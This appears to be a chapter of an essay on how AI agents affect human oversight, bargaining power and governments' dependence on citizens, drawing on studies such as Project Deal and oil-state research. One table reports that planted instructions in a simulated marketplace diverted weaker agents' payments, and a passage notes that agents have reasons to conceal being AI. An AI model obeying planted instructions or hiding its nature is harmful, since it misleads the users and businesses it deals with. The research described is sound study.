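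The same paper gives an example of how much time misplaced trust can waste. Reviewers were given drafts, 30% of which contained errors. When the instructions stated the true rate, reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews. When the instructions put it at 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. The reduced checking saved 21 minutes per draft but added an average of 135 minutes of later repairs, based on the experiment's assumption that each error would take 600 minutes to fix. It would have saved time overall only if each error took less than about 95 minutes to fix.

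The law can also keep people in the loop by requiring their approval. If every pharmacy needs a doctor's prescription, none of them can undercut the others by leaving out the doctor. The requirement stops competition from removing the doctor's approval, though it doesn't ensure that the doctor thinks carefully.

Finally, some customers want to deal with a person. They may find it easier to explain a problem to a human, or they may want somebody to blame. For them, a person can be worth paying for even if the software is faster and more accurate.

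### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence of pressure on human checking comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use.

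The average active developer went from making 21 changes a month to 44. Because there were also more developers, the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to check.

The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that got a written comment from a person also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved by a person without comment.

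Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 changes the company used to handle.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Commented on by a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by anyone | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing than before, but the amount of code nobody had looked at grew ninefold. The same could easily happen with personal agents. Ana might spend more time than ever on approvals while seeing a shrinking share of what her agent does.

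Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically, although no rival forced it to. Its target counted finished changes, and human review was holding them up. After the target took effect, changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to completion, even after allowing for their size.

It isn't clear that the company lost anything by checking less. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and bug fixes didn't become unusually common after AI-written changes. But He and colleagues had no direct data on failures in use or on how hard the code would be to maintain. If such problems take years to appear, the company would have removed its reviewers before learning how much they helped.

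Human code review also became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading about a quarter of the work of building Anthropic's next models. Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to classify the work, so these figures are better evidence of a trend than of an exact share. People still supervised the work, but the figures don't measure how much of it they changed.

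People can come under pressure even when nobody is trying to replace them. Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that one researcher with AI can produce more plausible papers in a weekend than a conference's reviewers can read in a review cycle. He expects AI eventually to both write and review the papers. Reviewers might prefer to read every paper themselves, but they can't if other people's software produces more than they have time to read.

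### How often agents still need people

If people only made the results worse, competition would remove them even where speed didn't matter. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that seems to support this, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues. It found that adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better at the task. Pairs also tended to do worse than the better partner working alone when they had to choose between options, but did better when they had to create something.

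Those experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, before AI agents could work for hours on their own. They mostly tested whether advice from an AI improved a person's answer. For an agent doing a long task, the more useful question is whether it can finish without help.

Competition often can't push people out of the loop, because agents still need human help. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did little of the high-level planning.

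These interventions needn't slow agents down much. If such a task takes an agent an hour, one ten-minute intervention adds only 17%. A company that refused to help would save those ten minutes but might lose the whole result. So for now, competition gives OpenAI a reason to keep people available, though perhaps to answer one question in an afternoon rather than to approve every step.

The figure is an average over six months, so the need for help could have fallen a lot by the end. It also leaves out tasks that failed. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. If the share of tasks needing help fell towards zero, this evidence would start to support the argument that people get pushed out.

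Companies also adopt agents more slowly than the approval arithmetic suggests. The software company in He and colleagues' study took ten months to reach its target, even with unlimited tools and enthusiastic managers. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by only about 12%, though the gain grew with use. In code from before 2022, the average gain was also about 12%, too small to rule out chance.

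Agents are particularly good at programming because a computer can often test the result straight away. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with law, where a qualified person has to judge the work, and with long-term planning, where nobody can check whether a plan was the best one. People may therefore stay involved in those fields for longer than we would expect from software companies' figures.

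### The people behind personal agents

Several companies that sell personal agents hire people to do what the software can't. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg relays a CNBC report on three of them: Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo.

One Dazzle customer wanted a new roof, a window repair and a glass table top. The AI confused the two kinds of glass and started working out whether the table top would fit the window. A human worker noticed and took over. Duckbill divides jobs into smaller pieces that people can do reliably, and Wajo uses people to make phone calls and solve the puzzles websites use to keep software out.

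Meta tried something similar with its Muse agent, according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. The company let half its employees use a version in which human contractors placed some of the phone calls. A Meta vice-president wrote that human callers could raise the success rate to 95–98% in some tests. Employees objected that private information could reach the contractors, and Meta withdrew the feature, at least for now.

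Some of these workers make up for the software's poor judgement, and better models might replace them. Others do jobs that the software could perhaps do itself if businesses were willing to deal with it. One Meta employee said that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard an AI. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* reports that Wajo's agent can call in a person when a business blocks agents or has no website. Those workers could keep their jobs no matter how capable agents became, but would lose them quickly if businesses started accepting calls from software.

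Duckbill's history suggests how the balance between people and AI can shift. Fast Company's *Duckbill blends AI and human intelligence for personal assistant service* describes how customers at first dealt only with human assistants, whom AI helped in the background. Now the company's software can pass tasks to people when it gets stuck.

Hired workers also do little to keep the customer involved. If a contractor negotiates Ana's internet bill, the human in the loop is the contractor. Ana knows no more about the deal than if an AI had made it, and she may have to share her account number with a stranger.

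Leaving customers out of the loop can still create work for them. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* describes a man in Bengaluru who asked an assistant called Faff to book a courier. It made bookings on three platforms, and the courier begged him to stop the AI from calling every minute. He then had to sort out the calls and a delayed refund, so the errand took more of his attention than he had expected.

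### What people want to keep doing

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. For each task, they said how much they would want an AI to do, from none (0) to all of it (4), if it could do the whole task.

| Area | Average score | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
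|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10% | 21% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 19% | 17% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 32% | 10% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16% | 15% |

Most people wanted something in between. Communication scored almost as high as travel, while work, physical health and creative work scored just under 2. People trusted a human worker and a human working with an AI about equally, and trusted an AI alone less.

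Those who wanted some help from an AI also described how it should work. In about two-thirds of the usable answers, they asked it to assist or collaborate, and in nearly half they asked it to do the task or take an action itself. A typical request was for an AI to find an appointment but ask before confirming it. In only 8.8% of answers did people explicitly ask to keep review, approval or the final decision. Some may have taken this for granted, but the share is fairly small if competition is going to make stopping for approval a bigger disadvantage.

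The survey probably overstates how keen people are on AI, since about 62% of the sample had a positive view of it and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable. It also asked about hypothetical agents, and people may behave differently when a real one could save them an hour.

### Can preference hold out against price?

Wheeler and colleagues also looked at which factors were associated with wanting an AI to do more. The table shows how much the 0-to-4 score changed with each factor, after allowing for the others.

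| Factor | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| One point more trust in the AI | +0.47 |
| Having used AI for that task before | +0.16 |
| One point more expected savings | +0.07 |
| One point more worry that life would become less fulfilling | −0.08 |

Expected savings and worry about fulfilment almost cancel out. Trust matters about six times as much as either, so people might hand over tasks they value simply because agents become more reliable. But these results compare answers given at one time, so they don't prove that making someone trust an AI more would change which tasks they want to keep.

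Whether a preference for doing something yourself lasts probably depends on whether other people can gain an advantage over you by choosing differently. If Ana enjoys cooking, nobody gains an advantage over her by having a machine cook, and she gives up only the time. The same is true of much of family life. Marissa Mayer, who runs Dazzle, said that when her daughter's teacher asked for three points about what made the girl special, she got the answer from her app. The Week's *Marissa Mayer* describes the backlash, in which commenters called this "bleak". A parent who prefers to write the three points herself can keep doing so indefinitely.

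Paid work is different, because an employer can set the pace. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools, according to He and colleagues. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people wanted an AI to do the whole task in only 11% of answers about work, but an employee may not get to choose. Ana could lose her say over how her hospital treats patients, even if she keeps cooking.

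Savings are somewhere in between. Ana can require her agent to ask before it trades, and accept a lower return. If the difference is $50 a year, she may think it worth giving up to understand her own money. If everyone else's faster agents raise the difference to $5,000, she would need a much stronger preference for approving trades herself.

Chess is a small test of whether competition pushes people out of the loop. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and the following year he played a match in which both players could consult a computer. For a while, teams of people and computers were very strong. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since improved so much that a person can usually add little to their choice of moves. In correspondence chess, where players are allowed to use programs,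 most top-level games now end in draws.

Yet people still play chess against each other, and Chess.com said in 2022 that it had passed 100 million members. Human chess survives partly because people enjoy playing it and spectators want to see people compete. It also depends on tournaments enforcing a ban on computer help, because a player who secretly used a computer would beat those who didn't.

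Chess is a good guide to what might happen to activities that people value for their own sake, but a poor one to medicine, investment or any other work whose customers mainly want the result. A patient wants the best possible diagnosis, whereas nobody needs a chess player to find the best possible move.

A bank could measure how much its customers value a human decision by offering the same savings service with and without one and charging the true difference in cost. If most customers still chose the human version after the automated one had built up a good record, their preference for human decisions would be stronger than the approval arithmetic suggests. Inside companies, researchers could give each new generation of agents the same long tasks and record how often human intervention improved the result. If intervention rarely helped, and companies that kept their reviewers lost business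 to those that didn't, probably only rules that applied to every company would keep people in the loop.

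## What happens when some agents are stronger than others?

Suppose Ana's phone company overcharges her by $300, and she tells her agent to get the money back. The company's agent runs on a better model, has the records of a million similar complaints, and can spend $50 on computing time for the dispute, while Ana's agent can spend 10 cents. Ana may not get her money back, even though her agent is completely loyal.

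Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks people could lose influence even if everyone had a loyal agent, partly because some agents would be stronger than others. Companies and states pursue goals too. He imagines that people have 60% of the world's power to act, companies 20% and states 20%. People's share would rise if only they got agents, but he finds it strange to expect that they will have AIs that do what they want while AI companies and the US government have none. If they all have agents, whoever pays for more computing power will probably have a stronger one.

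Large companies already win many disputes because they can afford better lawyers. Kulveit expects AI to make this worse. Today, even the best lawyer a company can hire is human, and Ana or her own lawyer might outsmart them. Nothing similar limits how much better the company's AI could be than hers.

Companies could also gain more than Ana from moving their thinking onto AI. A company has to spread its thinking over thousands of employees, who lose information and wait for each other's decisions, while Ana's one brain already does her thinking well. Even if the law let companies have more agents than Ana but not better ones, a company's agents could share everything and follow one strategy, while the agents of a million customers would each serve someone with different wishes and might struggle to act together.

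Kulveit still wants people to have AI representatives, because he thinks they help at the margin and that it would be worse if only companies and states had them. He admits that nobody has a good theory of how much a difference in intelligence changes the outcome of bargaining. His research group tried to study this by having AIs negotiate, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of funding.

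I think his argument is strongest where Ana can't walk away. When she sells a bike, she can. Suppose it is worth $40 to her and $80 to the buyer. If her agent knows her limit and sticks to it, the price can't fall below $40, however clever the buyer's agent is, so she loses at most $20 compared with an even split. She has no such protection in a lawsuit, or when a company already has her money.

The point about coordination depends on who supplies the agents. A phone company that gets a million complaints could spend $100,000 on a strategy for handling them, which is 10 cents per complaint. Ana can't spread the cost this way, but her agent's supplier could if it also had a million customers with phone bills. She would then depend on the supplier, another large company, being willing to fight the phone company.

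### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents of unequal strength by having them trade real people's belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend in a second-hand market. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then did everything else, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

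Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People later met to exchange the goods.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
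|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |

The differences in price were about a fifth of the median price of $12, and closer to an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

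People didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

With only 28 people, this can't prove that they were unable to tell good results from bad ones. If they had all chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would happen about a third of the time. But these people saw the results from all four markets side by side, while Ana would see only her own agent's result. If it sold her bike for $38, she would have no way of knowing that another agent could have got $65.

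Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in the first place.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded cheap items with colleagues, and no business was trying to exploit them. Opus may also have been better at choosing which deals to pursue, in which case the estimates overstate its advantage in bargaining. Newer models have overtaken both Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so the gap between today's best and cheapest agents could be larger or smaller.

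The results also suggest that better agents could lead to an arms race. If the buyer and the seller both upgrade from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by only 23 cents. But if only one side upgrades, the other loses about $2.50, so each has a reason to pay for the better agent. Better agents may also find worthwhile deals that weaker ones miss, so upgrading isn't entirely wasteful.

### What other bargaining experiments found

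In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other over real products, including cars and homes. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, where customers' agents had to search, ask questions and pay.

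| Experiment | What happened to weaker agents |
|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Buyers paid 1–2% more, and sellers took in 7–14% less |
| Liang and Xu | One side accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best |
| Bansal and colleagues | They fell for fake credentials, and instructions planted in a business's description often diverted all their payments to that business |

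These experiments, like Project Deal, show that weak agents can cost their users money. The results differ on how much money users lose and on whether the better model always gets the better deal.

Zhu and colleagues found that the seller's model affected the discount far more than the buyer's did. When the weakest model was selling, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points. When the weakest model was buying, changing the seller's model moved it by 14.9 points. If that holds more widely, Ana would gain little from upgrading her shopping agent, but shops would gain a lot from upgrading theirs. Project Deal found that the choice of model had similar effects for buyers and sellers, perhaps because the gap in knowledge between the two sides was smaller there.

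The buyers' agents also bargained less when they had more money. The average discount varied by nearly 9 points depending on the budget. Part of this difference may arise simply because an agent with very little money can only complete a cheap purchase. But some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. Ana might get a lower price by telling her agent that she can't afford much than by paying for a better agent.

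Liang and Xu found that more capable agents created more value but didn't always keep more of it. Before counting the cost of delay, the weakest group of models achieved 91.0% of the possible gains from trade, and the best group achieved 98.9%. Who got those gains depended more on which company had made the model. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one usually got more. But when the best models from different companies bargained with each other, Alibaba's kept only 27% of the gains as a seller, while Google's kept 48%. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise found no consistently strong link between a model's size and how well it negotiated. A person choosing an agent would therefore need to know how it bargains, which they couldn't infer from a high score on general tests.

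Instructions may matter more than Project Deal suggests. In Liang and Xu's experiment, who got what depended most on how patient each agent was told to be. They also cite a competition with 182,812 negotiations in which people's instructions to their agents were a central influence. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results varied more from person to person when agents negotiated for them than when they negotiated themselves. If instructions do matter this much, giving everyone an equally capable agent wouldn't make people equal in negotiations, because some would be better at instructing theirs.

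A better model doesn't fix every weakness either. In the Microsoft market, every model chose the first offer it received 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third, which gave the fastest business a roughly 10- to 30-fold advantage. When GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, saw 100 search results instead of three, its customers ended up 44% worse off. The customers and businesses were artificial and the models are about a year old, so newer agents may compare offers more carefully. If they don't, a company could win Ana's business by answering quickly instead of charging less.

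*Choose Your Agent* (2026) suggests that if Ana tries to make up for a weak agent by checking its proposals, she could make her results worse. In this experiment, 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. The AI's proposals created more total gains than people's own, but people who received them as advice often changed or ignored them and lost some of the benefit.

The size of the gap between agents affects who will pay for a better one. Suppose a better agent costs $240 a year and Ana spends $10,000 on things with negotiable prices. If it saves her 2%, as with the weaker buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, she saves $200, which is less than the agent costs. If it saves her 12%, as Project Deal's mean price implies, she saves $1,200. A business that spends $1 million would save $20,000 even at 2%. So even if the subscription costs the same for everyone, people and companies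 with more money have more reason to buy it.

Even an excellent agent can't create competition where there isn't any. In the MERIT experiments, sellers with a monopoly got higher prices. If only one company supplies broadband to Ana's street, her agent can't credibly threaten to switch providers.

### How companies respond to customers' agents

A company that can keep Ana's agent out doesn't need a better agent of its own. Amazon told Perplexity, an AI company, that the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser had no permission to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a temporary ban in March 2026, but a federal appeals court overturned it on 4 August.

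The Ninth Circuit was the first American appeals court to rule on how federal anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court held the user was the one entering Amazon's site, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity and gets back instructions for what to do next.

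The ruling gives agents limited protection. It was about whether Amazon was likely to win, and Amazon can still argue that using an agent breaks its terms of service. The result might also be different for an agent that contacts a shop from its maker's servers, so Meta's Muse, which runs in the cloud, could be in a weaker legal position than Comet.

Amazon said that agents threatened customers' privacy and made shopping on its site worse. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also complained about having to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers. Perplexity answered that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. It also told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools, according to Law360. The court found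 Amazon's evidence of harm weak, but a shop that earns money from advertising does lose something when its customers no longer see the ads.

Shops could respond by charging agents a different price. Suppose a shop makes $4 when Ana buys a kettle and $3 from the advertisements she sees while shopping. If her agent buys the kettle without viewing the advertisements, the shop could add $3 to the price. But if the agent compares every shop in the country, the shop might have to charge the agent less than it charges a person. Weak agents that reveal their budgets would be easy to overcharge. Separate prices could therefore help people with strong agents and hurt people with weak ones. For now this is mostly speculation, because the dispute with Amazon is about access rather than prices.

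Companies could also give agents worse service. The insurance company that kept hanging up on a Meta employee's AI was already doing this, whatever its reason. A company has to recognise agents to treat them differently, so agents have a reason to hide what they are. But if an agent hides this, Ana's bank will find it harder to tell it from a thief.

### A right to choose your own agent

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes letting people use an agent for anything they can already do in their own accounts. The agent would act in its user's name, have no more permissions than the user, and lose its authority whenever the user withdrew it.

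Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements. If the platform decides which agents to allow, it can wait until Ana and her agent's maker have put work into using the site, then block the agent or demand a share of the benefits. Knowing this, Ana and the maker put in less work. If Ana decides, the agent's maker has too little reason to prevent harm to other people, such as exposing her friends' messages. Zhang and Xu prefer the third arrangement, certification, in which a platform would have to accept agents that met standards for security, privacy and record-keeping, but could refuse the rest.

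This would help with blocking, but how much depends on who writes the standards. Large companies could push for rules that small agent makers can't afford to meet. Zhang and Xu's simulations illustrate the argument and don't estimate what would happen in a real dispute. A right of access also wouldn't help a person whose agent gets into the shop but bargains badly.

### A guaranteed minimum agent

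Governments could guarantee everyone an agent of a minimum quality, for example through the vouchers that Krier suggests. Liang and Xu's results offer some support for this. Moving from their weakest models to the mid-range ones removed nearly all the loss-making contracts, and moving to the best models removed only the last 0.6%. A fairly modest agent might therefore be enough to prevent most such contracts.

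Guaranteeing everyone an agent of a minimum standard wouldn't ensure that people got an equal share of the gains, and Kulveit expects companies to get a larger share. Governments would also have to keep raising the minimum as other agents improved. If the guaranteed agent were always two years behind the best, people who relied on it could be at a permanent disadvantage.

Access to an agent may not be the main problem, since Muse is free, as The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* notes. The article describes a contest between households and firms over who keeps the savings from AI. But Meta plans to take a cut of Muse's transactions, so a public guarantee would need to cover whom the agent serves as well as how capable it is.

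Another idea, discussed in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), is to certify how capable agents are so that people's agents can deal only with others of similar ability. That could work for a furniture sale between two people. It wouldn't help Ana with her phone company, which would have no reason to use a weaker agent unless the law required it. The paper also argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. If so, a world with unequal agents might still be fairer than a world without agents.

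### Neutral mediators

A neutral mediator program, like the one Obadia describes, could reduce a stronger agent's advantage. In the sale of Ana's bike, it would receive the two sides' limits, $40 and $80, and set the price at $60, so neither side could gain by being more persuasive or replying first. *Evolution of Market Microstructure* notes that existing standards let agents reach services, pay and prove who they are, but none determines who gets something that several agents want.

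An agent could still gain by exaggerating, as the neighbours bargaining over a concert could. If the buyer's agent reports $60 instead of $80, the price falls to $50, and a stronger agent would be better at guessing how far it can go without losing the deal. The mediator would also have to be neutral, which is hard to arrange if the platform running it also sells things.

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose intervening earlier, when people choose their agents. In their example, two people each choose a cheap or an expensive model to negotiate a contract, and the second person can add a tool that checks market prices. Expensive models create more value, but each person is better off choosing the cheap one.

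| Choices | First person | Second person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose cheap models, and the second adds the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both choose expensive models without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| A mediator bans the tool, and both choose cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Without a mediator, the two people end up in the first row, although both would prefer the second row. Banning the tool produces the highest total but leaves the second person slightly worse off. If that person were Ana, a mediator that banned the tool would take away her way to find out whether a price was fair.

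Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data on 13 older models to see what mediation might achieve. Restricting both sides to a selection of Google's models raised their combined gains by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models, and giving vouchers to people who followed the recommendation, raised them by about 30%. Neither figure measures how fair the weaker side's share was. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge this concern and suggest giving mediators fairness targets or forbidding them to make anyone worse off. But a platform acting as mediator would still have considerable control over which agents its customers used, and delegation rights are meant to limit that control.

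### Will the gap widen or close?

In simple deals, the gap between cheap and expensive agents could close as the cheap ones improve. The best models in Liang and Xu's experiment already achieved almost all the possible gains, so a better model could gain little more except by taking a larger share. In lawsuits and other complicated disputes, the gap could keep widening, because an agent may keep finding new arguments for as long as someone pays for computing time.

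Researchers could test this by repeating Project Deal with each new generation of models. They would compare the best agent with a free one, and give copies of the same model 1, 10 or 100 times as much computing time. In a voluntary sale, nobody can lose more than the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, so researchers should measure each agent's advantage as a share of that gap. They should also include disputes that neither side can walk away from, and have independent judges decide the result.

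If 100 times as much computing time gave an agent only a small advantage, and that advantage shrank as models improved, guaranteeing everyone a basic agent would protect people fairly well. If the advantage stayed large in disputes, Kulveit would be right that loyal agents aren't enough. Outside the laboratory, a consumer group could record each year what users of free and paid agents pay for the same insurance policy, and how often companies refuse to deal with each kind of agent.

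## Would governments still answer to people who delegate everything?

Ana's shares are safe only while the state enforces her right to them. The agent Sutskever describes is supposed to protect that right too, by arguing for its person's needs in politics. But this works only if somebody in government has a reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues argued that governments listen partly because they need people to pay taxes, work and fight. If AI did all of that, officials might no longer need Ana for anything, and would have less reason to listen to her agent, however well it argued.

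*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine (2025), states this worry most fully. (Rudolf Laine is the blogger L Rudolf L, who predicted a frozen distribution of wealth.) They argue that states and large companies look after people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. A state that lives on taxes from workers gains from good schools, roads and courts, because they make workers more productive. Educated workers can then bargain for more.

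AI that replaces workers would remove the financial reason. Many parents might still want a human teacher for their children, for example, but the state would no longer earn anything by paying for the school. Competition between countries could make this worse, because a state that taxed its AI companies to support people might fall behind one that let its companies spend the money on data centres. Sutskever told Patel that countries with friendlier rules would see faster growth.

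Technology has changed which people rulers need in the past. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and both power and wealth became less concentrated. Drago and Laine fear that AI, like bronze, would let a small elite dominate.

### What happened in oil states

Some governments already depend mostly on money their people didn't earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and *The Intelligence Curse* is named after the "resource curse" that is supposed to afflict them.

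Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently this can turn out. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt.

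*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. It estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points, after allowing for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the state's democracy score five years earlier.

The effect was much smaller in richer countries. The table shows the predictions of Ross's model for a country of 20 million people five years after it starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year.

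| Income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

Ross also found that governments were more democratic when more of their revenue came from taxes on income, profits and sales. Allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so low taxes may explain part of that effect but probably not most of it.

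Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with its own past. This is a serious weakness, because oil states may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built a study around that objection, using data going back to 1800. They found no resource curse, and concluded that 45 of 53 resource-reliant states had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

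Andersen and Ross (*The Big Oil Change*, 2014) reanalysed the same data and argued that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other states became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other states did so more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as the larger producers. This result holds when each country is compared with its own past. Haber and Menaldo had also judged the 53 states without comparing them with a control group. Many of the 53 became more democratic, but countries without oil moved further towards democracy.

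In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson say scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, although the two see substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. In *Ballots over Barrels*, they add that Guyana's huge recent oil discoveries haven't transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

Ana lives in a democracy, so it matters more to her that oil seems to keep dictators in power more reliably than it creates them. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies. There is also some evidence that the damage can be undone. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* follows 36 countries past their peak year of production and finds that governments became more accountable as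 production fell.

### Norway, Alaska and Kuwait

Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and is one of the best-governed countries in the world. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press when it found the oil, which fits the finding that windfalls don't undo democracies. But the other 70% of its revenue comes mostly from workers and the businesses that employ them. Norway shows that a good state can handle a lot of oil money, but it is weaker evidence about a state that needs nothing from its people.

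Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and since 1982 has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut because the law required legislators to approve the money each year. Angry voters elected a governor in 2018 who promised full payments, but the state has paid less than the old formula in most years since. Alaskans therefore kept some political influence without paying state income tax, though not enough to guarantee their dividend. But the federal government still taxes them and protects their right to vote.

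Kuwaiti citizens may be closer to Sutskever's comfortable non-participants. They pay no income tax, and most of those with jobs work for the state. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis are still well off, but they have lost much of their formal say over a government that didn't rely on them for money.

### How far AI money resembles oil money

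Governments would probably collect AI revenue from a few very large companies with few workers, as they do with oil. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. In their view, if it reaches a level like oil's share in Norway or Saudi Arabia (75%), the curse is taking hold.

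AI could be worse than oil in some ways. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them, because its oil will run out. AI keeps improving, so a state that lives off it may have no such reason. An oil state also needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will turn up, while a state with capable robots might need neither. Oman's rulers had to worry about a revolt, but a government whose AI could spot every plot early might not have to.

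Other differences between AI and oil favour people. The countries leading in AI include rich democracies, where oil has done the least harm. The tax evidence may also not apply to AI at all, because Ross counted taxes on company profits together with taxes on wages. His measure wouldn't distinguish a government funded entirely by taxes on five AI companies from one funded by taxes on millions of workers, so his result doesn't show whether the two governments would treat workers the same way.

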